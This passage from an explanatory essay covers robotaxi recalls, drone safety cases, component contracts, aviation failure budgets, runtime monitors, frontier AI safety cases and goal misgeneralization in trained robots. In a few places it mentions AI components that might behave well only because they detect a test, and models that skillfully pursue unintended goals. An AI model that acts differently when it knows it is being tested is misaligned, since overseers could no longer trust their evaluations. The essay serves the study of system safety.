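In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas, without injuring anyone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when the robotaxi was traveling above 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would keep going. It could then plan a path that left too little time to avoid a collision.

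The predictor's confidence matters as well as its prediction. Suppose a planner ignores any outcome with a probability below 2 percent. If the other vehicle has a 30 percent chance of stopping but the predictor estimates 1 percent, the planner does not prepare for a stop. In this case, the error fairly clearly starts in the predictor.

Another Zoox recall that spring involved missing information. A person on an electric scooter hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle. When it did, the planner responded as it would to an empty road.

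A Waymo recall from December 2025 is harder to trace to one part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles, some of which stopped or slowed for school buses but then drove on while the buses' lights were flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo's software had long had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, so the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the problem, but no collisions.

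The old feature had not caused this behavior before the update, and the new prediction method caused it only in combination with that feature. Waymo fixed this by making the car prioritize staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the feature arguably contained a dormant fault that the new predictions activated.

This case supports the wide sense of "misaligned" better than most sensor failures do. The car had two reasonable goals, stopping for school buses and not obstructing them, and pursuing one jeopardized the other. Reviewers who compared the two goals could have found the conflict before the update, though not that a change in prediction would expose it. In the narrow sense, it is still only a mistake, even though the filing says the software "reasoned that it should proceed".

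The problem continued after the repair. On January 12, 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as a preliminary finding, that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Here a person supplied the wrong label, and the car acted on it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the recall had fixed the defect, since most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the repair.

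Sometimes even the company's own filing does not identify a single component as the source of an error. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Waymo worked on both problems and also made its cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company issued two more recalls in November, one of them again for closed freeway lanes. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

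Engineers can also stop an error partway along the chain. Avride, another robotaxi developer, recalled 223 test vehicles in August 2026 because they could move sideways into other traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence." Avride's updates restricted those maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Such a block can stop errors from several sources, including undiscovered ones, but it fails if the software does not detect the other vehicle. Contracts between components are a more systematic way to set these limits.

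## Can guarantees about components be added up into a safety case?

Most of the evidence about a drone's safety comes from tests of its parts, but people under its route need the whole drone to be safe. Engineers can combine guarantees about parts into a guarantee about the whole if each part gets the kind of input it needs and the parts fail independently. These conditions are often harder to establish than the guarantees, and meeting them does not show that the engineers chose the right safety requirements.

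### From a top claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a combination of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false, such as "the altimeter is accurate to 3 meters." Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In traditional engineering, engineers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into claims about components, processes and operating conditions.

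Suppose the top claim is that a drone is acceptably safe for deliveries in winds of up to 10 meters per second on a route with 50-meter trees. Engineers first list the hazards, which include hitting a tree, losing stabilization over people, and landing on someone. For the first hazard, they set a safety requirement that the drone cruise at a true height of at least 55 meters. They then assign requirements to the parts and collect evidence that each part meets them.

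| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Route map | Show everything taller than 50 meters | Regular aerial surveys |
| Planner | Never send a cruise setpoint below 60 meters | Analysis of all code that can set the height |
| Altimeter | Read within 3 meters of the true height | Flights past markers of known height, in rain and cold |
| Altitude loop | Stray no more than 2 meters from the setpoint, apart from altimeter error | Flights in strong wind with light and heavy parcels |

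These requirements use the same error margins as the earlier height calculation, so together they keep the drone at or above 55 meters.

Tests of individual components cannot show that the list of hazards is complete or that the map is still correct. The crane that two drones hit in Arizona had been up for only about two hours, so even a daily survey could have missed it.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that took similar steps. One used a PX4 drone to study inspections of underground mines, where there is no GPS. Its hazards ranged from flying too close to a surface to causing an explosion. The team derived safety requirements from the hazards, focused on getting the drone to retrace its path and land after a failure such as signal loss, and looked for failures that depend on one another. Another project, on a robot arm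 for capturing space debris, had 20 requirements. Tests on physical hardware exposed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

### Joining contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees when certain assumptions hold. Two contracts are compatible if the supplying component's guarantee about an input implies the receiving component's assumption about it. If the altitude loop assumes readings within 3 meters of the true height, an altimeter accurate to 1 meter satisfies that assumption, but one accurate only to 4 meters does not.

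A join can fail even when the numbers appear to match. Suppose the altimeter's contract guarantees that each reading is within 3 meters of the drone's height at the moment of measurement, but allows the reading to arrive half a second later. The altitude loop's contract assumes that readings are within 3 meters of the drone's present height. If a downdraft makes the drone sink at 4 meters per second, the error can reach

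3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 meters

The loop's assumption is then false, so its guarantee no longer applies. The drone may still clear the trees, but nobody has shown that it will. The altimeter and the loop would each pass tests against its own contract. One fix is an altimeter that is accurate to 2 meters and reports within a quarter of a second, which brings the largest error back to 3 meters.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for interface descriptions that specify units, coordinate systems, timing, uncertainty, and what a component should report when it cannot determine the answer. Schiaparelli's engineers had no such description for the motion sensor's flag.

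Feedback adds a further difficulty because it can make contracts depend on each other. An attitude estimator might be accurate to 2 degrees only while the drone tilts less than 30 degrees, and the attitude loop might keep the tilt below 30 degrees only while the estimate is accurate to 2 degrees. Both guarantees still hold if the drone starts level on the ground with an accurate estimate, and if each part's guarantee at one moment ensures that the other's assumption holds at the next. But if the flight computer restarts in mid-air at a tilt of 40 degrees, neither guarantee applies.

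### What local proofs establish

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves a general result about nested components. Each component has a condition that its state must always satisfy, a rule for permitted changes, and a vote on any change it would make together with others. A coordinator at the level above checks the votes and adds conditions on the group's combined state. The whole hierarchy meets its top-level specification if every lowest-level component keeps its condition and meets its specification, every coordinator's conditions survive all permitted changes, and every coordinated group meets its own specification. Each coordinator needs only the specifications of the components directly below it, not their inner workings. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result.

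The proof covers only the conditions that someone has written down. In one of Gopinath's examples, two AI agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor approves only totals of up to 5. After the first agent spends 2, the supervisor approves this and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent spends 6. The total of 8 passes the check because it is within the budget, but the supervisor would not have approved it.

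A proof of safety also does not show that a system is useful. For example, a drone that never takes off meets a requirement to avoid hitting trees. Gopinath therefore argues that a specification should list what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do.

The assumptions have to be compatible too. If one contract assumes that the drone cruises above 60 meters and another assumes that it cruises below 55, no flight can satisfy both. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so engineers could prove that this drone was safe whether or not it was. Even compatible assumptions may stop being true during a flight, and then the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the drone.

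### How civil aviation budgets for failure

Contracts like these treat a part's guarantee as certain as long as its assumptions hold. Real parts sometimes break, so engineers also have to combine probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one way for airliner manufacturers to do this under a rule amended by the agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule requires failures with worse effects to be less likely.

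| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

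British regulators derived the last figure during the certification of Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit for each failure is therefore part of a budget for the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible catastrophic failures and each just met the limit, the total would be ten times the budget. According to the FAA, the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and meeting one of them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

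A separate rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer cannot satisfy it by calculating that such a failure is very unlikely. Any set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Engineers cannot rate the severity of a failure by looking at the part alone. For example, Boeing's "major" rating for an unwanted MCAS activation depended on what it expected pilots to do. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that pilots will notice the problem and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error.

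### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose an aircraft has two flight control channels, either of which can keep it flying, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

or 1 in 10 billion, ten times better than the limit for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The chance of losing both from that cause is

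0.01 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

or 1 in 10 million. This is 1,000 times the first result and 100 times the limit. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable that one too. To meet the limit with these two channels, engineers would have to keep the shared fraction below about 0.009 percent, or roughly one failure in 11,000.

The FAA recommends several ways to look for shared causes. Engineers examine equipment installed close together, because a leak or a loose part in one system may damage its neighbor. They study outside events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes. They also look for errors in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect both channels. The FAA also lists sensors that supply several systems as a possible shared cause.

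Hidden failures also weaken redundancy. If a backup channel can fail unnoticed and engineers test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has failed by the end of that period is about 1 in 1,000. The chance that the backup has failed and the main channel also fails in the next hour is 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. Testing the backup every 10 hours would reduce that chance to 1 in a billion.

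Software errors do not fit this arithmetic well. Two channels running identical software will make the same mistake given the same input, and a missing requirement has no meaningful failure rate per hour. The FAA says exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the possible states. It instead accepts a disciplined development process, including checks that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them. The process must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. This is sensible, but evidence of how carefully a team worked does not give engineers a probability they can multiply.

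### Why test flights cannot show one in a billion

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it completes n hours without a failure is

e<sup>−λn</sup>

To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, engineers need about 3/λ hours of operation without a failure, because a system with failure rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of running that long without one. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, they need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. The count would have to start again after any software change that could affect the failure rate.

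Testing a single channel is much easier. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 test rigs could complete in 125 days. Engineers could test each channel this way and multiply the failure rates, but the product is valid only if the channels fail independently, and separate tests provide no evidence of that. Showing by testing alone that shared causes disable both channels less than once in a billion hours would again take 3 billion hours of running them together. Dividing the system into parts therefore makes independence the hardest claim to support, and engineers have to support it mainly by analyzing the design.

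### Learned components

A learned component makes contracts harder to write because nobody specifies its behavior line by line. A method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, adapts the traditional safety case to this problem. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the safety requirements it inherits.
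2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure in a trained model.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it using separate data or other methods.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

A drone flying at 15 meters per second and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 22.5 meters to stop. Half a second of delay adds 7.5 meters and a safety margin adds another 5, so the drone's camera-based detector must report a crane at least 35 meters away. If the camera takes ten pictures of the crane before that point and the detector misses it in 10 percent of pictures, the chance of missing it every time is only 1 in 10 billion if the misses are independent. They may not be, because a gray crane against gray cloud may be equally hard to see in all ten pictures.

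The contract must therefore state the conditions in which the detector works. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive such conditions for a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians while moving. They work backward from a collision to the events that could cause it, such as a missed detection or weak braking, and then to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting, speed and a wet road. A learning program refines the limits using simulated drives. As printed, two of the rules conflict. In the same light and fog, one excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. The conflict may be an omission, but it shows why engineers need to check machine-generated contracts for contradictions.

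Standards for cars address part of this problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as fog blocking a working camera's view. ISO 21448 therefore applies to many specification errors and violated assumptions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, but it is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

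In aviation, the FAA's 2024 guidance refers manufacturers to established standards for software and electronic hardware. These standards rely heavily on tracing a design back to its requirements, which is difficult when the behavior depends on millions of learned parameters. EASA, the European regulator, proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed certification throughout a system's life as an open research challenge.

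### CUBICS: a contract for each situation

An average can hide the conditions in which a learned component fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore give a component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as fog at dawn or a clear day, and update it as evidence arrives. They tested the method on an object detector with a large set of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people overall, or about 65 percent, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

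The method does not treat 5 out of 22 as an exact rate. It adds two imaginary cases, one success and one failure, which gives

(5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.25

It also reports high uncertainty because there is so little evidence. The foggy-night images contained only one truck, which the detector missed. The estimate for those conditions is 1 in 3 rather than zero, with even higher uncertainty. An engineer could respond by collecting more foggy images or by keeping the vehicle off the road in fog.

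Herd and colleagues apply the method to one component at a time and leave the combination of contracts across components to future work. An invented example shows what such a combination might offer. Suppose a drone has a camera and a laser sensor. Each misses an obstacle 50 percent of the time in fog and 0.1 percent of the time otherwise, and 1 percent of flights are in fog. Averaged over all flights, each sensor misses about 0.6 percent of obstacles. Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same obstacle about 0.0036 percent of the time. Working through the two situations separately gives

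0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25 percent, about 70 times as high. The fog is a shared cause that the averages conceal. Separate contracts for fog and clear air would reveal it, although the calculation still assumes that the sensors fail independently within the fog.

The approach has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues acknowledge. It treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one. It assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although a model's performance can drift. The number of situations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and many of them would have almost no data. The method also cannot estimate the risk in a situation that nobody thought to include.

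### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance removes the need to prove that a learned controller is always safe. Zheng and colleagues recommend an established design called Simplex, in which a learned controller normally flies the machine while a monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a safety limit. If it is, a simpler, verified controller takes over. A milder option is a shield, which blocks individual unsafe commands but leaves the learned controller in control.

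The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose a drone is descending at 6 meters per second, the backup takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and it can then slow the descent at 5 meters per second squared. The drone will fall another

6 × 0.3 + 6²/(2 × 5) = 5.4 meters

To keep the drone above 55 meters, the monitor must switch controllers at 60.4 meters or higher, and at 63.4 meters if the altimeter may read 3 meters too high.

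Adding a monitor and a backup to a learned controller can make the evidence manageable. If the controller needs the backup once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail in one of every 10,000 such cases, the drone breaks its safety limit about once in 10 million hours. Engineers can measure both rates in tests if they test the backup in the kind of emergency that triggers it.

Gopinath points out that a fallback's guarantee cannot rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the switch. If a faulty altimeter triggered it, for example, a backup that uses the same altimeter would offer no protection. Stopping is not always safe either, since an emergency landing could put the drone on a busy road. Zheng and colleagues note that a switching threshold chosen from test results is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

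The larger problem in Zheng and colleagues' agenda is how to combine different kinds of evidence. A proof about a controller, a detector's test score and a record of past flights have different strengths and assumptions, and none of them automatically shows that the whole system is safe. They propose recording which claims depend on which evidence, rather than merging the evidence into a single confidence score. After replacing one part, engineers would then need to recheck only the claims it affects. This is a research program, not yet a tested method, and it would still miss any dependency that nobody had recorded.

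### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems have borrowed the same structure. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) suggests defining the unacceptable outcomes, dividing the deployed system into subsystems, and assessing the danger from each one before assessing how they might cause harm together. A developer can argue that the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI can be trusted to behave well, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

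The argument from incapability does not work for an attitude loop, because even a very simple loop can crash a drone. Engineers instead argue that the loop works correctly within stated limits. This argument is closest to the argument from trust, except that engineers don't have to worry that the loop behaves well only because it has detected a test.

Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional method is harder to apply to modern AI. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no correct answer to test against, so they compare the model with an older system or a human, neither of them certified. An outside supplier may also make changes to the model that the system's owner does not control. Simpler machines can change too. The two Amazon drones that fell in Oregon had recently received a software update that produced false altitudes. But an altimeter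 reading at least means the same thing between updates, whereas a language model's behavior can change with the wording of a request.

### Which view this favors

The drone's safety case best supports a moderate version of the systems view. Tolerances and contracts can be combined, and failure rates can be multiplied when the failures are independent. But engineers derived every requirement from a hazard to the whole drone, and testing a single part cannot show that failures are independent or that the list of hazards is complete. Leveson's objection to judging parts in isolation is therefore strongest before the contracts are written.

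The view that any part with a target can be misaligned helps identify assumptions missing from a contract, such as a rule that only one altitude loop may control the drone's height. But comparing targets would not have revealed the late altimeter reading, because the altimeter and the loop had no conflicting targets.

None of the calculations for the drone depend on whether a component has goals or knowledge. That would matter for a component that could recognize when it was being tested.

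People still have to decide whether a clearance of 5 meters is enough, and whether the drone should fly over a school at all. Gopinath writes that a checked local step "does not supply a legitimate specification."

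## Does training a controller instead of designing it change the answer?

Engineers can read a hand-written controller's target in its code. A trained controller may have thousands of parameters and no line that states a target, so its developers have to infer the target from its behavior. Even if they train it on the right objective, it can learn to hold the wrong target skillfully.

### How a robot learns to walk

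In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A neural network called a policy receives sensor readings and issues commands. The simulator calculates the resulting motion, and a reward function scores it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so commands that led to more reward become more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a policy this way for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They simulated 4,096 robots at once on flat ground, and training took about an hour on one graphics card. The policy sets target angles for 12 joints 50 times a second, and a conventional feedback loop at each joint produces the torque. The reward is a weighted sum of 16 terms, listed here with the likely purpose of each.

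| What the term measures | Weight | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | 1 | Going where the operator wants |
| Match to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Facing the right way |
| A constant reward for staying up | 0.5 | Not falling |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus half a second | 0.5 | Taking full steps instead of shuffling |
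| Squared error in body height | −50 | Keeping clear of the ground |
| Squared sine of the body's tilt from level | −5 | Keeping the body level |
| Squared distance of the feet from their normal positions | −10 | A stable stance |
| Squared vertical speed; squared rolling and pitching rates | −2; −0.05 | A steady ride |
| Squared change in command; squared torque; squared joint acceleration | −0.02; −0.00025; −0.00000025 | Smooth motion, low energy use and little wear |
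| Distance of the joint angles from their normal standing pose when the command is to stand | −1 | Standing still in a normal posture |
| Foot speed while touching the ground | −0.2 | Not slipping |
| Joint angles beyond 90 percent of their range | −10 | Protecting the joints |
| Number of body parts that hit something | −1 | Not hitting things |

An operator doesn't ultimately care about any of these terms, and the weights determine how training trades one against another. The penalty for a 10-degree tilt is 5 × sin² 10°, or about 0.15. The penalty for a speed error of 0.2 meters per second is 1 − e<sup>−4 × 0.2²</sup>, also about 0.15. Training will therefore tend to favor a 10-degree tilt if it prevents a speed error larger than 0.2 meters per second, whether or not the operator would agree.

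A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so developers also vary the simulated physics, a method called domain randomization. Wang and colleagues varied the ground's friction, pushed the robot every 15 seconds, and applied steady forces of up to 70 newtons in random directions. The real robot later walked with an 8.5-kilogram load, which weighs about 83 newtons, so its skill extended somewhat beyond its training.

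### Three ways training can fail

The first possible failure is a badly written reward. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a racing drone that works out its position by viewing the course's gates through its camera. They trained its control network in a simulator that did not accurately model errors in these position estimates, so they had to add a penalty for looking away from the gates. Without the penalty, a policy could score well in simulation by flying fast with its camera pointing elsewhere, then get lost on the real course.

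A policy can also lose its competence in new conditions. In tests with sustained forces, Wang and colleagues' simplest policy, which used only current sensor readings, had an average survival rate of 68 percent. A policy that also estimated the force from recent readings reached 95 percent.

In goal misgeneralization, the policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended target. Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the training reward helps distinguish this failure from one caused by a badly written reward.

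| Failure | Score on the training reward | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written reward | High | Skillful, but not what people wanted |
| Loss of competence | Low | Stumbling, drifting or getting stuck |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Skillful pursuit of a different target |

### Level with the floor or level with gravity?

Suppose developers want a legged robot to carry open containers, so its back must stay level with gravity. They reward it for doing so but train it only on flat ground. The robot can sense the angle g between its back and true level, and can work out the angle f between its back and the floor from its leg joints. Its stabilizer learns to drive a blend of the two to zero:

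wg + (1 − w)f = 0

On flat ground g and f are always equal, so every value of w earns the same reward and training cannot determine which one the robot learns. On a slope of s degrees, f = g − s, and the robot settles at

g = (1 − w)s

On a 10-degree slope, the robot stays level if w is 1, but if w is 0, it tilts with the floor and spills what it is carrying. The reward function doesn't cause this error, because with Wang and colleagues' weights the tilt would reduce the reward by 0.15.

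Pushing the robot helps distinguish a wrong target from a loss of skill. A robot that has lost its skill may sway or fall, whereas this one promptly returns to the same 10-degree lean. But a steady lean could also come from weak control, as with the drone that settled below its setpoint because its parcel was too heavy. Developers can check by adding weight, which should increase the lean if the control is weak but leave it unchanged if the robot is tracking the floor. Such a robot should also lean 5 degrees on a 5-degree slope and not at all on flat ground, which would rule out a constant sensor error.

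The most direct test is to change one cue without the other. On flat ground, developers can add 10 degrees to the floor angle that the stabilizer receives and leave the gravity reading unchanged. If the robot then leans by 10 degrees, the stabilizer is aligning it with the floor rather than with gravity.

Whether the lean is a failure depends on what the developers wanted. The reward in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (2020) is designed to keep a four-legged robot's body parallel to the slope. *UniPoint* (2026) describes a humanoid rewarded instead for keeping its body upright, although this shifts its weight relative to its feet on steep slopes.

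Adding slopes to the training would separate the two cues, but it would not correct a reward that used the wrong reference. *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) describes how measuring balance against a horizontal plane introduces an error on a slope. To avoid this error, the paper's reward uses a plane estimated from the foot on the ground.

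If the leaning robot's specification covers only flat ground, the engineers would say the slope violates an assumption. If the specification includes slopes, they would say the robot has malfunctioned. "Goal misgeneralization" is a more useful diagnosis because it means the reward was right but the training conditions were too narrow. The developers need to know this to fix the robot, and the engineers' diagnoses leave it out.

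### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

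Either "run right" or "reach the wall at the end" would explain this, so they made the end wall passable to tell the two apart. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "run right". In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. The varied obstacles in the original training levels did not help, because they never separated the coin from the right-hand end. Similarly, varying the friction under the legged robot would not separate gravity from the floor.

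Rare exceptions may not be enough, because most training maximizes average reward. If 1 percent of the legged robot's trials are on a 10-degree slope, following the floor lowers its average reward by only 0.0015, about as much as a speed error of 2 centimeters per second. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that ordinary domain randomization can produce goal misgeneralization in simple grid worlds. The paper recommends minimizing the worst regret, which is the gap between a policy's reward in an environment and the highest reward possible there. On the slope, the robot's regret would be 0.15 however rare the slope was. Existing methods for doing this were more robust in the experiments, but they did not always find the best policy.

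Researchers have also begun trying to predict such failures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways, tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and proposed a method for predicting their behavior from their training.

### Robots that carry out a familiar task instead

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which is based on reward, applies to them only by analogy. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

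High scores on LIBERO can hide serious weaknesses. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made modest changes to the tasks, such as moving the camera, changing the lighting or rewording the instruction. One model, π<sub>0</sub>, fell from 94 percent success to 16 percent when they moved the camera, and to 7 percent when they changed the arm's starting position. Rewording did less damage to most models, but not because they understood language well. OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one case, the arm was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

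Newer models perform much better under the small changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 88 percent success across LIBERO-Plus, including 96 percent with altered starting positions and 91 percent with reworded instructions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model scored 97 percent on LIBERO and 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus without further training. But a reworded instruction still describes the same task, so a model can pass this test even if the instruction has little effect on its actions.

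*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models on different tasks in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task 0.4 percent of the time and the old training task 79 percent of the time. For a newer model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, the figures were 13 and 61 percent. In one group of scenes, removing the object used in the old task doubled average success across three models, from 20 to 40 percent, so the models could do some of the requested tasks they had failed.

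*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what π<sub>0.5</sub> does when a task changes. In 381 trials, the model followed a familiar behavior 69 percent of the time and the changed request, at least approximately, 27 percent of the time. Its movement became incoherent in the other 4 percent. A second model, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, followed familiar behaviors in 73 percent of the same trials.

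In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted their positions slightly. The arm adjusted to the shift every time, so it was not simply replaying earlier movements, but it reached for the object in the old target's place instead of the one named in the instruction.

Chen and colleagues also dispute the claim that such models simply ignore language. A new instruction sometimes led π<sub>0.5</sub> to perform a task that was neither the original nor the one requested, so the words had some effect. The researchers suggest that the instruction selects a familiar movement, which the model then adapts to what the camera shows. To test what the model's internal signals do, they swapped in signals computed for another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the swap, but it never completed the other task.

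Real robots make similar errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an arm that had to pull a book straight out of a shelf, or lift it out vertically if another book lay on top. Training demonstrations with a white background usually showed the straight pull. The arm therefore often pulled straight when the background was white, even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The arm succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84 percent.

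Chen and colleagues' remedy also changed the training data, by including demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in visibly different scenes. With the same number of demonstrations, a real robot arm's success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

These results are good evidence that trained robots can competently do the wrong thing. They are weaker evidence about low-level control, because in a layered machine the planner would choose between butter and soup. The bookshelf robot is closer to the slope example, since it had the right book but used the wrong motion.

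### Would a controller without search just fall apart?

Demski, who distinguished selection from control, thought that a learned controller with no internal search would be more likely than a searching system to become incoherent in new conditions, meaning that its behavior would no longer fit any simple goal. One of Hubinger's co-authors argued that this is because a searching system will still look for outputs that score well on its objective when its input is strange, whereas a controller may just stop working.

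Neither was confident in this argument. Demski thought it very possible that a controller, perhaps one that works like a guided missile, could stay coherent while serving a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

The later evidence supports his caution. The CoinRun agent had no built-in search, yet it pursued the wrong goal coherently. π<sub>0.5</sub> did the same in most of Chen and colleagues' trials. That model generates movements by refining random noise in small steps, without explicitly comparing alternatives, although a large network could conceivably learn some form of search that nobody has identified.

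However, the ratio of 69 percent to 4 percent is not a general rate, because Chen and colleagues chose changes that made a familiar behavior conflict with the requested one. Other changes may cause more incoherent failures. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera cut one model's success rate from 95 percent to 4 percent, but that drop does not show whether the arm was reaching for something else or flailing. None of these studies compared controllers with and without search, so Demski's claim about which kind is more likely to become incoherent remains untested.

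### When one network does everything

The drone's planner, position loop and attitude loop exchange setpoints that engineers can read. Some newer designs merge these components. Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone has one small network that takes the estimated state, chooses how to fly the course and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a similar network that can fly quadcopters of two different sizes.

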